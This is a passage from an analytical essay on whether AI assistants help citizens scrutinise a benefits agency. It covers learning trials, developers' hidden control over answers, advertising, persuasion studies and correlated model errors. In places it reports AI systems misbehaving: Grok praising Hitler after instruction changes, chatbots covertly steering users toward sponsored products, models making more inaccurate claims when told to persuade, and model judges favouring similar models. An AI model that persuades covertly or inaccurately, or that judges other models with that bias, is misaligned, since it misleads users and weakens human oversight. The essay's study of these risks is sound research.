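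In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, Contractor and Reyes (2026) found the opposite. They gave 211 American undergraduates up to 35 minutes to study blockchain, carbon capture or gene editing and write an essay about it. Half of the laboratory sessions allowed AI. On a test immediately afterwards, without AI, students from those sessions scored 7.2 percentage points higher than students from the other sessions, or 0.28 standard deviations. A week later they were 3.9 points ahead, or 0.21 standard deviations, which is not quite statistically significant by the usual standard (p = 0.068). They also wrote better essays that week without help.

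Some of the immediate gain may have come from cheating. More students in the AI group broke the rules during the first test, and leaving out those who admitted it reduces the gain to 0.15 standard deviations. Nobody broke the rules on the test a week later, so cheating can't explain those scores. Contractor and Reyes also averaged the results of 14 other studies and found a gain of 0.19 standard deviations, though many of those studies used specially designed tutors rather than ordinary chatbots.

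The participants' goals may explain much of the disagreement. Contractor and Reyes told students that their main task was to learn, and rewarded correct answers with lottery tickets. Most students who used AI asked it to explain concepts. Shen and Tamkin encouraged engineers to work as fast as they could, although the engineers knew a quiz was coming, and many let the assistant write the code.

Results within each trial also varied with how people used the assistant. Engineers who only asked it conceptual questions averaged 65 per cent on the quiz, about the same as those who coded by hand, while those who handed over all the coding averaged 39 per cent. Students who had AI do their writing submitted better essays at first, but had no such advantage a week later. These comparisons rest on small groups, with only seven and four people in the two groups of engineers, and participants chose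 how to use the AI. Perhaps the more curious ones asked for explanations and would have learned more anyway.

The tenant resembles the engineers more than the students. She opens the app because her payment has fallen and she wants the money back, and nobody will test her on the income rules. Other people seem to approach politics as practically. *Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that seeking information, writing and processing documents made up 89.5 per cent of users' turns in political conversations with AI, and that much of this was the kind of paperwork that public programmes impose on citizens.

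The trials measured different things, and some of these say much more than others about understanding.

| Outcome | Results with an assistant | What it says about understanding |
|---|---|---|
| Recall of facts | Contractor and Reyes found a gain, in a test that also covered concepts | Little, since people can repeat facts they don't understand |
| Correct belief | Luettgau and colleagues found the same improvement as with a search engine | Little, because a person can believe a true claim without knowing why it is true |
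| Explanation | Worse advice in Melumad and Yun's experiments, better unaided essays in Contractor and Reyes's | A good deal, especially if the person has no notes |
| Use in a new case | Worse debugging in Shen and Tamkin's trial and worse unaided problem-solving in Liu's | The most, because memory alone isn't enough |
| Confidence | Unchanged in Contractor and Reyes's trial, and similar to Google users' in Taylor and Richey's | Nothing by itself, but next to a test score it shows whether people know what they lack |

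In another trial, with 117 students, Yizhou Fan and colleagues (2025) found that ChatGPT improved students' essays, but they detected no difference in how much the students learned or how well they applied it elsewhere.

### When a clear answer ends the search

The evidence on confidence is more reassuring than the older psychology would suggest. Melumad and Yun's participants said they had learned less from summaries, and their advice was indeed thinner. Contractor and Reyes's students learned more with AI but rated their knowledge no higher than the other students did. In neither study do people seem to have overestimated what they learned. Taylor and Richey's result is harder to interpret. Their AI users were as confident as Google users, which may not be a good sign if searching the internet also inflates confidence, as Fisher and colleagues found.

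Asking users whether they learned something is a poor way to measure whether they did. In *Learn, Explore and Reflect by Chatting* (2025), people tried a chatbot that gives voting advice and then rated how far they agreed that they had "gained more understanding of the political landscape". The median answer was 5 out of 7. People who liked AI or frequently used chatbots reported larger gains. They may have learned more because they knew how to use a chatbot, or they may just have been more willing to give it credit.

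The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen explains in *The Seductions of Clarity* (2021) that people use the feeling of clarity as a signal to stop investigating, because nobody has time to investigate everything. This is reasonable, since real understanding usually produces the feeling. But people can have the feeling without the understanding, and then they stop too early. The mistake is hard to correct because someone who has stopped looking is unlikely to come across evidence against her view.

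Nguyen thinks people can deliberately exploit the feeling of understanding. Real understanding makes it easy to connect facts and explain new ones, so anyone who wants to end an inquiry can offer a set of ideas that gives the same feeling of ease. His examples are conspiracy theories, which have a ready explanation for every event, and the simple scores that bureaucracies use to sum up complicated work. An agency could, for example, give its payment system a single "fairness score" of 94 out of 100. The tenant would feel that she knew how fair the system was, and might never ask whose underpayments the score left out.

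An assistant could have the same effect without anyone intending it. "The system counted your holiday overtime as regular pay" is short, true and satisfying. It answers her question about her own case so well that she may not ask why the agency chose a system that makes this mistake. If users rate satisfying answers higher, a developer that trains its assistant on those ratings could end up with one that makes things feel clear faster than it helps users understand them.

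But clear explanations are often clear because they are right, and a tenant who distrusted them all would do worse than one who believed them. Nguyen recommends being suspicious only when an explanation comes with unusual ease, much as people have learned to be wary of food designed to be irresistible. This is sensible advice, but following it takes effort when the tenant feels the least need to make any.

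The experiments only partly support Nguyen. Melumad and Yun's participants stopped sooner when they had a summary, as he would predict. But they also reported shallower knowledge, so they may have stopped because the summary was convenient rather than because everything seemed clear. Researchers could test his view directly by asking people to rate their understanding after an assistant's explanation, explain the matter themselves, and then rate their understanding again, as Rozenblit and Keil did with zips.

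### Assistants that leave the user some of the work

Developers can also build assistants that withhold part of the answer. Aysa Fan describes a trial by Bastani and colleagues (2025) with about a thousand high-school mathematics students. An ordinary GPT-4 tutor improved practice results by 48 per cent, but the students who used it then scored 17 per cent lower than students without AI on an exam they took without help. A second version, which gave hints instead of solutions, improved practice results by 127 per cent, with no detectable loss on the exam.

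The hints seem to have prevented most of the harm, which is encouraging because the two versions used the same model with different instructions. But the trial doesn't show that students who got hints did better in the exam than students who had no AI.

People improved more in a study where they did the task themselves and an AI judged their work. According to Aysa Fan's account, Kumar and colleagues (2026) had 968 people practise expressing empathy while an AI evaluated and guided them. The participants improved by 0.98 standard deviations on most of the measures. An assistant could do something similar for the tenant by asking her to explain why her payment fell, then pointing out what she missed.

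Questions alone may not be enough. Alsaiari and colleagues (2026) compared types of AI feedback given to 329 students over a semester. After prompts that only asked them to reflect, 12.1 per cent revised their work, compared with 27.5 per cent when the AI combined such prompts with direct advice. Beginners often didn't know what to do with the questions. A tenant who has never seen an income rule would probably have the same trouble if her assistant answered every question with another question.

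Also, few people would probably choose to be questioned. Some products already offer a learning mode, including ChatGPT and Anthropic's programming assistant. Yet when Anthropic classified 574,740 conversations that students had with its chatbot, nearly half were direct requests for an output with little further engagement. Students at least have a reason to learn the material, because they have exams to pass. The tenant has an appeal due on Friday and needs the rule and a draft letter. An assistant that made her work them out first would be failing her.

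There is more room for questions when she has to judge for herself. Before an election in which benefits policy is an issue, the assistant could ask her to predict how a change would affect a neighbour with seasonal work, then show her where she went wrong. That might take five minutes, though she may not want to spend even that long on policy.

### Years of reliance

Most of these experiments lasted less than an hour. The longest delay before testing was in Barcaui (2025), which gave 120 people a surprise test after 45 days. Those who had studied with unrestricted use of a chatbot scored 11 percentage points lower than those who had studied in the traditional way. *The calculator analogy* notes that language models are too new for anyone to have studied their long-term effects.

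The closest available evidence comes from the records of learning platforms. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a website for programming contests, from 2018 to 2025. Users whose practice showed stronger signs of reliance on AI tended to improve more slowly, except for those linked to the teams of two elite competitions. Rismanchian and colleagues (2026) found that after ChatGPT's release, students on another platform spent less time on problems that AI could solve. The students did worse on supervised tests of what they remembered, while their unsupervised scores rose. Neither study assigned people to use AI, so other changes over those years could explain the results.

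The people in these trials were also trying to learn a skill, or at least their teachers wanted them to. None of the trials followed citizens who relied on an assistant to keep up with a public institution, so we don't know whether such people gradually learn how the institution works or lose the habit of asking. More accurate assistants wouldn't settle this, because they would give people more correct beliefs but fewer reasons to check anything.

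Researchers could test what real benefit claimants learn by giving some an assistant that only answers questions, others one that also asks them to make predictions, and the rest only their letters. After a year, with the assistants switched off, the claimants would explain a change in their own payment and predict what would happen to someone with a different job. They would then read a new letter, written after the agency had changed its income model, and the researchers would record who noticed that the old explanation no longer applied.

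## The developer's power over what the citizen is told

If the tenant rarely checks her assistant's reports, she is trusting its developer to decide what goes into them. She already relies on the people who run the agency, but representatives, auditors and tribunals watch them for her. None of these bodies has the job of watching the developer.

### Two chains of agency

Political scientists often describe democratic government as a chain of principals and agents, in which each party acts for the one before it and usually knows more. The tenant elects a representative, the representative and his colleagues set up the agency, and the agency buys its payment system from an AI supplier. When the tenant starts using an AI assistant, she creates a second, shorter chain parallel to this one.

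| | Citizen, representative, agency, AI supplier | Citizen, assistant, developer |
|---|---|---|
| What she hands over | Making and running housing policy | Reading and interpreting what the agency does |
| Who gives the orders | Each party instructs the next | She and the developer both instruct the assistant |
| Who else is watching | Opposition parties, auditors, journalists, courts, other tenants | Researchers and journalists now and then, but they don't see her conversations |
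| What she can do about a failure | Vote, complain, appeal | Complain, cancel, choose another assistant |

The assistant takes instructions from both its developer and the tenant, and the developer's take priority. OpenAI's published rules for its models, the Model Spec, rank the company's instructions above the user's when they conflict. This is sensible when a user wants help with a crime, but it also means the tenant can't overrule the developer by telling the assistant to be frank with her.

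The citizen chooses her representative partly on the basis of what her assistant has told her about the agency, so a developer that influences those reports also influences her choice, which is where the government's chain begins.

A developer can change what an assistant tells a citizen in several ways that she wouldn't see. In training, it decides which kinds of answer the model learns to give. It writes hidden instructions, called a system prompt, that the model receives before every conversation, and an employee can rewrite them in minutes. It can change how the search tool ranks sources, so that an agency's press releases appear before an auditor's criticisms. It can also replace the model with a new version under the same name. Many assistants are apps built on another firm's model, so both companies can make some of these changes, and the one she pays may not know what the other has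 changed.

### Who decides when the assistant knows more

The tenant keeps the right to decide what to do about the agency. In *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, Aghion and Tirole (1997) explain why such a right may give its holder little control. They distinguish formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over the decision. Shareholders, for instance, have formal authority over a company's board but limited control over it, and top executives often just approve what their divisions propose.

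In the model, a principal and an agent each try to find out which of several projects is best. The principal succeeds with probability E and the agent with probability e. If the principal succeeds, she picks her own favourite. Otherwise she accepts the agent's suggestion, because some projects would be disastrous for her and his favourite is on average good for her. The agent therefore has real authority with probability (1−E)e, the chance that he succeeds and she doesn't.

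Suppose the tenant has to respond to a change in benefits policy. She has a 10 per cent chance of working out the best response herself, and her assistant has a 90 per cent chance of arriving at a recommendation. The assistant then in effect decides 81 per cent of the time (0.9 × 0.9), when she doesn't know the best response and it has one to recommend. She decides on her own knowledge 10 per cent of the time, and in the remaining 9 per cent neither knows what to do.

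The citizen may still be better off with the assistant. Suppose her best response is worth 100 points to her, the assistant's recommendation is worth 80 on average, and doing nothing is worth zero. She can then expect about 75 points with the assistant (10 + 0.81 × 80) and only 10 without it.

But the better the assistant is, the less she gains by learning anything herself. Raising her own chance of being informed by one percentage point is worth 0.28 points when the assistant is informed 90 per cent of the time, but would be worth 0.60 if it were informed only half the time. Downs's citizen already had little reason to study the government, and she has even less once she has a good assistant.

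The 80 points stand for what Aghion and Tirole call congruence, or how well the agent's interests match the principal's. They treat it as fixed, but note that employers can raise it through recruitment and training. Here the developer does the training. If the developer changed the assistant so that following the recommendation was worth only 60 points to her, she could still expect about 59 points with the assistant and 10 without it. A developer can therefore make the assistant much less useful to her before she would be better off without it, even if she notices.

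### How much a biased adviser can tell her

In that calculation, the tenant either accepts or ignores the assistant's suggestion. She might instead take the developer's interests into account when she reads a report. Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, worked out how much a listener can learn from a better-informed speaker whose interests differ from hers, when both know about the difference and she can't check what he says.

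Suppose the agency's treatment of irregular earners can be anywhere from 0 (fair) to 1 (terrible), with every value equally likely. The tenant wants the strength of her protest to match that value, and her loss is the square of the gap between the two. The developer hopes to sell software to the agency, so it wants her protest to be weaker than that value by a fixed amount b, its bias.

The assistant can't credibly report the exact number. If the citizen believed it, the developer would gain by having the assistant report a number b lower. She would expect this and add b back, which would give the developer a reason to go lower still. She can believe only vague reports, such as "fairly good" or "bad", because a false one would move her further than the developer wants. Crawford and Sobel show that the speaker in effect reveals only which of several intervals the truth lies in. In this example,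 there can be at most N intervals, where N is the largest whole number for which 2N(N−1)b is less than 1.

- With b = 0.01, the assistant can send up to seven different messages, since N = 7 gives 0.84 and N = 8 gives 1.12.
- With b = 0.1, it can send two. "Bad" means that the true value is above 0.7, and "not bad" covers everything below.
- With b = 0.25, even N = 2 gives exactly 1, which is too much. Only one message is left, and it tells her nothing.

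In the two-message case, the assistant switches from "not bad" to "bad" at 0.7. At that point the developer would like the citizen to respond at 0.6. She responds to each message at the middle of its interval, 0.35 for "not bad" and 0.85 for "bad", and these are equally far from 0.6. "Not bad" therefore covers everything from 0 to 0.7, which includes a good deal of mistreatment.

A tenant who doesn't know about the bias believes an exact number that is 0.1 too low, so she protests too little nearly every time. Her average squared error is still only about 0.01, compared with about 0.03 for a tenant who knows about the bias and gets only the two vague messages. But the tenant who knows sometimes protests too much and sometimes too little, so her mistakes cancel out over many cases, while the trusting tenant's mistakes all favour the developer. If a million people trust the same assistant,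 the agency will face consistently weaker protest than its conduct deserves.

The model applies only to what she can't check. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* contrasts it with models in which the facts are verifiable and a speaker can withhold them but not lie. The overtime report is closer to the second kind, because she can check it against her pay slips. If the assistant has read an audit but doesn't mention underpayments, she can ask why only if she knows it read the audit. She could also consult a second source. Lu (2017) finds that a listener does well to consult advisers whose biases are small and opposite, though even then she can't learn the whole truth.

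### Why the threat to switch is weak

Customers usually discipline a bad adviser by leaving. This works poorly for what the economists Michael Darby and Edi Karni (1973) called a credence good, a service whose quality the buyer can't judge even after using it. Their main example was repairs. A driver whose car works again can't tell whether she needed the new part.

Loukas Balafoutas and colleagues (2013) tested what sellers do with this advantage by sending researchers on taxi rides in Athens. Drivers took longer detours with passengers who seemed not to know the city. The tenant is in a similar position when she asks about the agency's motives. She can judge only whether the assistant is quick, polite and cheap, and eventually whether it wins appeals, so competition will mostly improve those things.

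Some people do seem to change assistants over something they can see. In early 2026, Anthropic ran Super Bowl commercials mocking advertising in chatbots. AdExchanger's *In OpenAI’s Ad Business, Advertisers Come Third* reports that daily downloads of Anthropic's assistant, Claude, rose from about 63,000 in January to a peak of about 225,000 in mid-February, and that its daily users increased by 11 per cent after the game. The publicity alone may explain much of this, and nobody knows how many of the new users left a rival. They were also reacting to advertisements, which are easier to notice than a one-sided summary of an audit. To switch, a tenant who did notice such a summary would have to set up a new assistant with years of letters and pay slips.

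### Changes to Grok, and silence in Chinese models

The clearest cases of a developer changing an assistant's political answers involve Grok, made by Elon Musk's company xAI. In February 2025, users found hidden instructions for Grok to ignore sources claiming that Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. An xAI executive blamed an employee, and the company removed the instruction. In May, Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions. xAI attributed this to an unauthorised change and began publishing Grok's instructions.

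In early July 2025, xAI's published instructions for Grok included one not to avoid politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated. Within days Grok was praising Hitler, and xAI withdrew the instruction and apologised. The New York Times, in *How Elon Musk Is Remaking Grok in His Image* (2025), asked Grok 41 political questions under successive versions of its instructions. By 11 July the changes had moved its answers to the right on more than half of the questions and to the left on about a third.

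People caught these changes because users had extracted the hidden text or because the answers were bizarre. A developer that wanted to play down a benefits agency's mistakes could use much less noticeable wording. But Grok's owner didn't get fine control over its answers. In June 2025 Musk complained publicly about its answer that right-wing political violence had been deadlier than left-wing violence since 2016, and a third of the later shifts went in the opposite direction from the rest.

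In China the state decides what assistants leave out. Since 2023, public AI services there have had to uphold "core socialist values". Under a 2024 technical standard, a model should refuse at least 95 per cent of a set of forbidden test questions and no more than 5 per cent of a set it should answer. Jennifer Pan and Xu Xu (2026) asked Chinese and American models 145 questions about Chinese politics. DeepSeek's model refused about a third, while OpenAI's and Meta's refused fewer than 3 per cent. The Chinese models also gave shorter and less accurate answers when they did reply. Users may find it harder to notice what a short answer omits than to notice a refusal.

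### Advertising in assistants

OpenAI announced in January 2026 that it would test advertising in ChatGPT for people on the free and cheapest plans. Under the original terms, reported in The Decoder's *OpenAI will soon test ads in ChatGPT*, labelled ads would appear below the answer, and conversations about health, mental health and politics would have none.

Both the business and the rules have since changed quickly. *OpenAI Allows Some Health & Finance Ads In ChatGPT* (Southern, 2026) reports that OpenAI changed its advertising rules four times between March and August, when it began to allow some ads for health and finance. By the end of August the ads were earning money at a rate of $1 billion a year, according to OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026). In October, OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries* put the number of advertisers at over 100,000 and the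 number of countries at 89. The Information's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Ads to 26 More Countries* gives 20,000 advertisers for late August, so the number had grown fivefold in two months.

OpenAI promises "answer independence", meaning that ads don't influence what ChatGPT tells people. The system's design fits this promise. Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Isn't Planning Prompt-Level Reports For ChatGPT Ads* describes a model that reads the conversation for signs that the user might buy something and writes search queries for matching ads, which then compete in an auction. Advertisers see only totals, such as the number of clicks. According to AdExchanger, an OpenAI executive said at an industry conference that the company ranks user trust first and advertisers last, and that its partners would like it to do some things that it can't.

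The tenant can't check any of this. *OpenAI's New Business Model*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, points out that users have no access to the training, so they can't audit whether the company has subtly adjusted answers to favour a product. Outside firms have begun to verify where the ads appear, but Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Monetization With Visual Ads And Branding Tools* describes these checks as a way to keep brands away from unsuitable conversations, which protects the advertiser. Digiday's *OpenAI would like to remind marketers* notes that Facebook also made promises about privacy, and suggests watching what OpenAI does when its $2.5 billion target for advertising revenue becomes harder to reach.

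None of this is evidence that ads have changed ChatGPT's answers, but an experiment gives some idea of what would happen if they did. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) had 2,012 regular readers choose an e-book to keep, using either a search engine or a chatbot. The researchers had secretly marked a random fifth of the books as sponsored, and promoted them in different ways. Afterwards they asked participants which books the system seemed to have favoured. The detection score is the share of those guesses that were right, counting zero for anyone who noticed nothing.

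| How the system promoted sponsored books | People who chose one | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search engine listed them first | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot listed them first, with neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot tried to persuade people to choose them | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot tried to persuade people and hide that it was doing so | 40.7% | 9.5% |

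Placement alone made little difference, which is reassuring about ads that really do stay below the answer. Changing the chatbot's instructions had a large effect, and labels barely reduced it. The tenant might be harder to steer, because people may care more about their rent than about which novel they get. But she can't inspect the agency's motives the way she could inspect a book's cover.

### How far conversation can move opinion

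In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) tested whether language models can change people's political opinions. They had 76,977 British adults each discuss a political issue with one of 19 models, which had been told which side to argue for. Participants rated their agreement on a 100-point scale before and after the conversation.

The developer's work after the model's basic training mattered a great deal. OpenAI used the name GPT-4o for both a March 2025 version, which moved opinions by 11.8 points, and an August 2024 version, which moved them by 8.6. The two were thought to be equally large, so the difference probably came from the later training. The share of claims that were inaccurate was also about 12.5 percentage points higher for the newer version.

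Telling a model to use plenty of facts and evidence also made it more persuasive, moving opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 when it was told only to be persuasive. When the newer GPT-4o was told to use facts and evidence, 62 per cent of its claims were accurate, down from 78 per cent with other instructions. Tailoring the argument to the person added less than half a point, so a developer wouldn't need to know much about the tenant to persuade her.

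*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports later experiments that compared AI with skilled people. One group was 56 debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. They had done about eight hours of paid research and could earn bonuses of up to £1,000. They moved opinions by 8.3 points, and AI moved opinions by 4.6 points more than they did. In another test, people decided how much of a £1 bonus to give to Save the Children. Professional fundraisers increased the average gift by 6.6 pence, and AI by 21.3 pence.

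The AI's advantage seems to come from how much it can write. When it was limited to human speed and message length, its checkable claims fell from about 37 to 12 per conversation, and it did no better than debaters who had practised against it. People were very bad at noticing false claims. Their sense that their partner had made things up barely correlated (0.05) with the share of claims that were inaccurate.

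When the researchers contacted people again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. The donations experiment left no lasting difference.

The researchers also paid these volunteers to talk, typically for 14 minutes, with a model instructed to persuade them. A tenant's assistant has no such instruction unless someone gives it one. But the tenant might consult it every week for years, and the researchers don't know whether repeated conversations would sustain the effect or add to it. They warn that the companies that build and control the models could tilt public arguments by deciding which positions their models will argue for. The companies could do this even if everyone had equal access to the models.

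### Tests of political balance

Developers have published tests that suggest they aren't using this power to favour one political side. In *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025), Anthropic gave models pairs of requests on the same subject from opposing political viewpoints, and had a model grade whether both got equally good help. Claude Opus 4.1 scored 95 per cent for even-handedness, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 94, GPT-5 scored 89 and Llama 4 scored 66. Anthropic chose the test and the grader, but the results it published put two competitors, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4, slightly ahead of its own models. OpenAI estimated in the same year, by its own method, that fewer than 0.01 per cent of ChatGPT's answers showed signs of political bias.

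In a less flattering independent study, Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall (2025) asked 10,007 Americans to judge answers from 24 models to 30 political questions. On most questions, respondents thought nearly all the models leaned left, and Democrats often agreed. Respondents saw less slant when the researchers told the models to be neutral. A perceived slant isn't always a real one, since an accurate answer may favour one side. The study doesn't suggest that developers were pushing a common agenda of their own, and it shows that one sentence of instructions can make an assistant fairer as well as less fair.

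In a trial by Luettgau and colleagues, ordinary chatbots moved people towards believing true statements about as much as a search engine did. In ordinary use, present assistants probably inform the tenant about party politics more than they mislead her.

All these tests measure slant between left and right, or errors on subjects that many people know about. An assistant could treat every political party fairly and still be too favorable to a benefits agency that buys from its developer, and questions about abortion or taxes would not reveal this.

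### Developers with other customers

Such a conflict of interest is quite likely, because governments are large buyers of AI. In August 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each offered their assistants to American federal agencies for $1. In January 2026, the British government chose Anthropic to help build an assistant for GOV.UK, its website for public services. A company can sell to a government and still report on it honestly, as newspapers do when they carry government advertising. But the government may pay the developer far more than citizens do. Suppose, with made-up figures, that 50,000 tenants each pay £60 a year for an assistant, or £3 million in total, and the housing-benefit agency offers the same developer a contract worth £20 million a year.

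The assistant's answers could become biased without anyone at the company ordering it. Staff might promptly fix an error that made the agency look bad, because its managers would complain, but leave one that flattered it, because no tenant would notice. After a year of this, the remaining errors would mostly favour the agency. A developer that had lost the contract to a rival could have the opposite bias, because it could gain from making the agency's system look worse than it is.

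Governments can also press developers directly about content. In July 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to buy only language models that were "truth-seeking" and ideologically neutral, and the government decides what counts as neutral. The order doesn't apply to the versions the public uses, but a developer may not want to maintain two sets of political rules. In the same month, Missouri's attorney general demanded documents from Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Meta because some chatbots had ranked Trump last among recent presidents for his record on antisemitism.

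Some pressure of this kind is legitimate. A government may reasonably object if an assistant gives voters the wrong polling date. But the pressure is awkward here because the tenant uses the assistant to watch the government. The officials in her chain of representatives are supposed to answer to her, and if they can pressure the developer, they have some influence over what she holds against them.

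### Whether the developer answers to her

The table applies each element of Bovens's definition of accountability to the developer and to others the tenant already relies on. It describes how they usually operate in a democracy such as Britain.

| | Assistant's developer | Newspaper | Political party | Agency official |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duty to explain | Some duties under consumer and data-protection law, and whatever the company has promised | Little duty to readers, but it must defend a damaging claim in court if someone sues | None in law, but silence costs votes | Must justify decisions to superiors, auditors and tribunals |
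| Who can question it | Users can question the assistant, which can't explain the company's choices | Readers, rival papers and sometimes a press regulator | Members, opponents and journalists | Parliament, auditors and people who appeal |
| Evidence for judging it | Answers that only one user sees, from a model she can't inspect | Articles that anyone can read and keep | A public programme and voting record | Files that outsiders can partly obtain |
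| Consequences | Lost customers, bad publicity and occasional legal action | Lost readers, corrections and damages | Defeat at an election | Reversed decisions, discipline or dismissal |

The agency's official does best on every point of comparison. The tenant can't question him herself, but a tribunal can, and he must reply. If the developer treated her badly, she could complain to customer service or, in a serious case, go to a court or a consumer regulator. None of them is likely to ask why the assistant described the agency's system as careful with public money.

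Newspapers and parties are a fairer comparison, because they too tell people about the government without being accountable to each of them. Parties are openly partial, and many newspapers have owners with political aims. Slanted news can change how people vote. Stefano DellaVigna and Ethan Kaplan (2007) estimated that the arrival of Fox News on local cable television raised the Republican share of the vote in the 2000 presidential election by 0.4 to 0.7 percentage points. Readers rarely check what they read in a newspaper, and most couldn't say how its editors choose stories. By this standard, the developer's lack of accountability to the tenant is not unusual.

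In some ways the assistant serves the citizen better than a newspaper or a political party does. She can't ask a newspaper what it left out of a report, or get a party to put its opponents' case in good faith. The assistant will try to do both at any hour, including on questions about her own payment.

A tenant who relies on her assistant loses the checking that better-informed readers do without her having to ask. If a newspaper prints a false account of the agency's income model, the agency can demand a correction, a rival paper can expose the mistake, and a welfare adviser may see it and write in. Her assistant's report goes only to her. If it gave 50,000 tenants the same misleading account, each would see a plausible answer, and nobody who could correct it would know that the others had received it too.

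## Whether the assistant is an independent and equal check

Even if the developer is honest and sells nothing to the agency, its assistant could be a poor check if it makes the same mistakes as the agency's AI systems or is much less capable than they are.

### When two checkers miss the same cases

The agency might run an AI checker over its decisions before it posts the letters, and tenants' assistants might check the decisions again afterwards. If each misses 20 per cent of wrongful decisions and the misses are unrelated, only 4 per cent (0.2 × 0.2) get past both.

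More get through if the two have correlated errors, meaning that they tend to go wrong on the same cases. When each misses a share m, and r is the correlation between their misses, the share that both miss is

m² + r·m(1−m).

The first term is the overlap that chance alone would produce, and the second is the extra overlap from the correlation. If r is 1, they miss exactly the same cases. With m = 0.2 and r = 0.6, they both miss the same 13.6 per cent of cases (0.04 + 0.6 × 0.16).

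Tenants most need their assistants for the wrongful decisions that the agency has already missed, which are 200 out of 1,000. Assistants whose errors were unrelated to the agency's would catch 160 of these, but if the errors were correlated at r = 0.6, they would catch only 64. A developer that tested its assistant on all 1,000 would measure 80 per cent accuracy either way, so a good accuracy figure doesn't rule out correlated errors.

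### How similar the mistakes of different models are

Companies train language models on much of the same text and by similar methods, so the models' mistakes are likely to be related. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Kim, Garg and colleagues examined the answers that 71 models gave to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time, compared with a third by chance. On another set of questions, with 349 models, the figure was 42 per cent, compared with 13 per cent by chance. Models from the same company agreed more, but so did more accurate models, even those from different companies.

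These percentages cover only cases where both models failed, so they aren't values of r. They still matter to the tenant, because if her assistant and the agency's system give the same wrong answer, she will probably take their agreement as confirmation.

Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, measured a quantity much closer to r. Across 15 models from nine companies, the correlation between two models' errors on the same questions was 0.46 on a mixture of easier tests and 0.38 on a harder one. It was almost as high for models from different companies as it was overall. In the benefits example, with these correlations, 10 or 11 per cent of wrongful decisions would get past both checkers.

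Adding more models may help less than such figures suggest. Chen gave 67 models the same 330 mathematics problems, and all of them failed on 17 (5.2 per cent). A statistical model fitted to the correlations between pairs of them predicted only 2.3 per cent. The number of problems is small, but the difference suggests that every model fails on some questions for a common reason.

An assistant that assesses the agency's reasoning has to judge another system's answers, and models seem to give similar models higher marks than they deserve. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) had nine models mark written answers from 39 others without seeing the correct answers. It measured similarity by how often two models agreed, including on wrong answers, beyond what their accuracy would produce by chance. Models more similar to the judge tended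 to get higher marks, with an average correlation of 0.84. Part of this correlation arose because better models earn higher marks and also tend to resemble one another. Controlling for accuracy reduced it to between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge.

These judges are now old, but newer ones also share mistakes. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) asked GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 to pick the better of two responses. Each was right more than 90 per cent of the time. Their errors had a correlation of 0.56, and they made the same mistake 7.7 times as often as they would if their errors were unrelated.

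The closest test to the tenant's problem is in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026), which gave 15 models 305 multiple-choice questions. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time. The average model was right on about 75 per cent of questions. If the models' errors had been unrelated, a majority vote would have been right on about 98 per cent, but the actual vote was right on 84.3 per cent, less than the best model's 90.5. Models did worst on administrative and procedural law, the areas a benefits appeal would involve.

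None of these studies measured mistakes in benefit decisions. An assistant may also be more independent of the agency than two chatbots are of each other, because the agency's income model may not be a language model. The models in the Colombian test had to answer from memory, while the tenant's assistant can read her pay slips, so it can find a mistake even if it reasons much like the agency's checker.

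### Choosing a more independent assistant

Choosing an assistant from a different company than the agency's supplier may not help the tenant avoid shared mistakes. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) reports experiments in which a second model from another family was no more independent than one from the same family. The second model improved accuracy by 10 percentage points when its errors were least like the first's, and by 3 when they were most alike, although this pattern comes from only six combinations.

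A less capable model can sometimes be the better second check, because its errors may be less correlated with the first model's. Hossain and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.07 between the errors of leading models and those of small open models. If one checker misses a share m₁ and the other misses a share m₂, the share that both miss is m₁m₂ + r√(m₁(1−m₁)m₂(1−m₂)), where r is the correlation between their misses.

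Suppose the study's error rates held for wrongful benefit decisions, and the agency's checker missed 8 per cent of them. If the tenant's assistant was a second leading model that also missed 8 per cent, and its errors correlated with the checker's at r = 0.56, 4.8 per cent of wrongful decisions would get past both. If the assistant was a small model that missed 34 per cent, with a correlation of 0.07, 3.6 per cent would get past both. But if the small model also wrongly flagged about a third of the correct decisions, tenants would get many false alarms.

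### A million citizens with the same assistant

If a million citizens watch an agency, it may seem that a million checks are in place. But when they all use the same assistant and ask it the same question, they are close to having one. Hossain and colleagues use a standard formula for how many independent checks a group of n checkers is worth, when ρ is the average correlation between their errors:

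n / (1 + (n−1)ρ).

As n grows, this approaches 1/ρ. The table applies the formula to their results and to those of *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026), in which small models made rough numerical estimates. The last row extrapolates to a million copies of one model, using the correlation between that model's repeated answers.

| Checkers | Correlation of errors | Independent checks they are worth |
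|---|---|---|
| Ten judges made from five small open models | 0.21 | 3.5 |
| Three leading models from different companies | 0.56 | 1.4 |
| Thirty different small models | 0.59 | 1.7 |
| A million copies of one small model | 0.91 | 1.1 |

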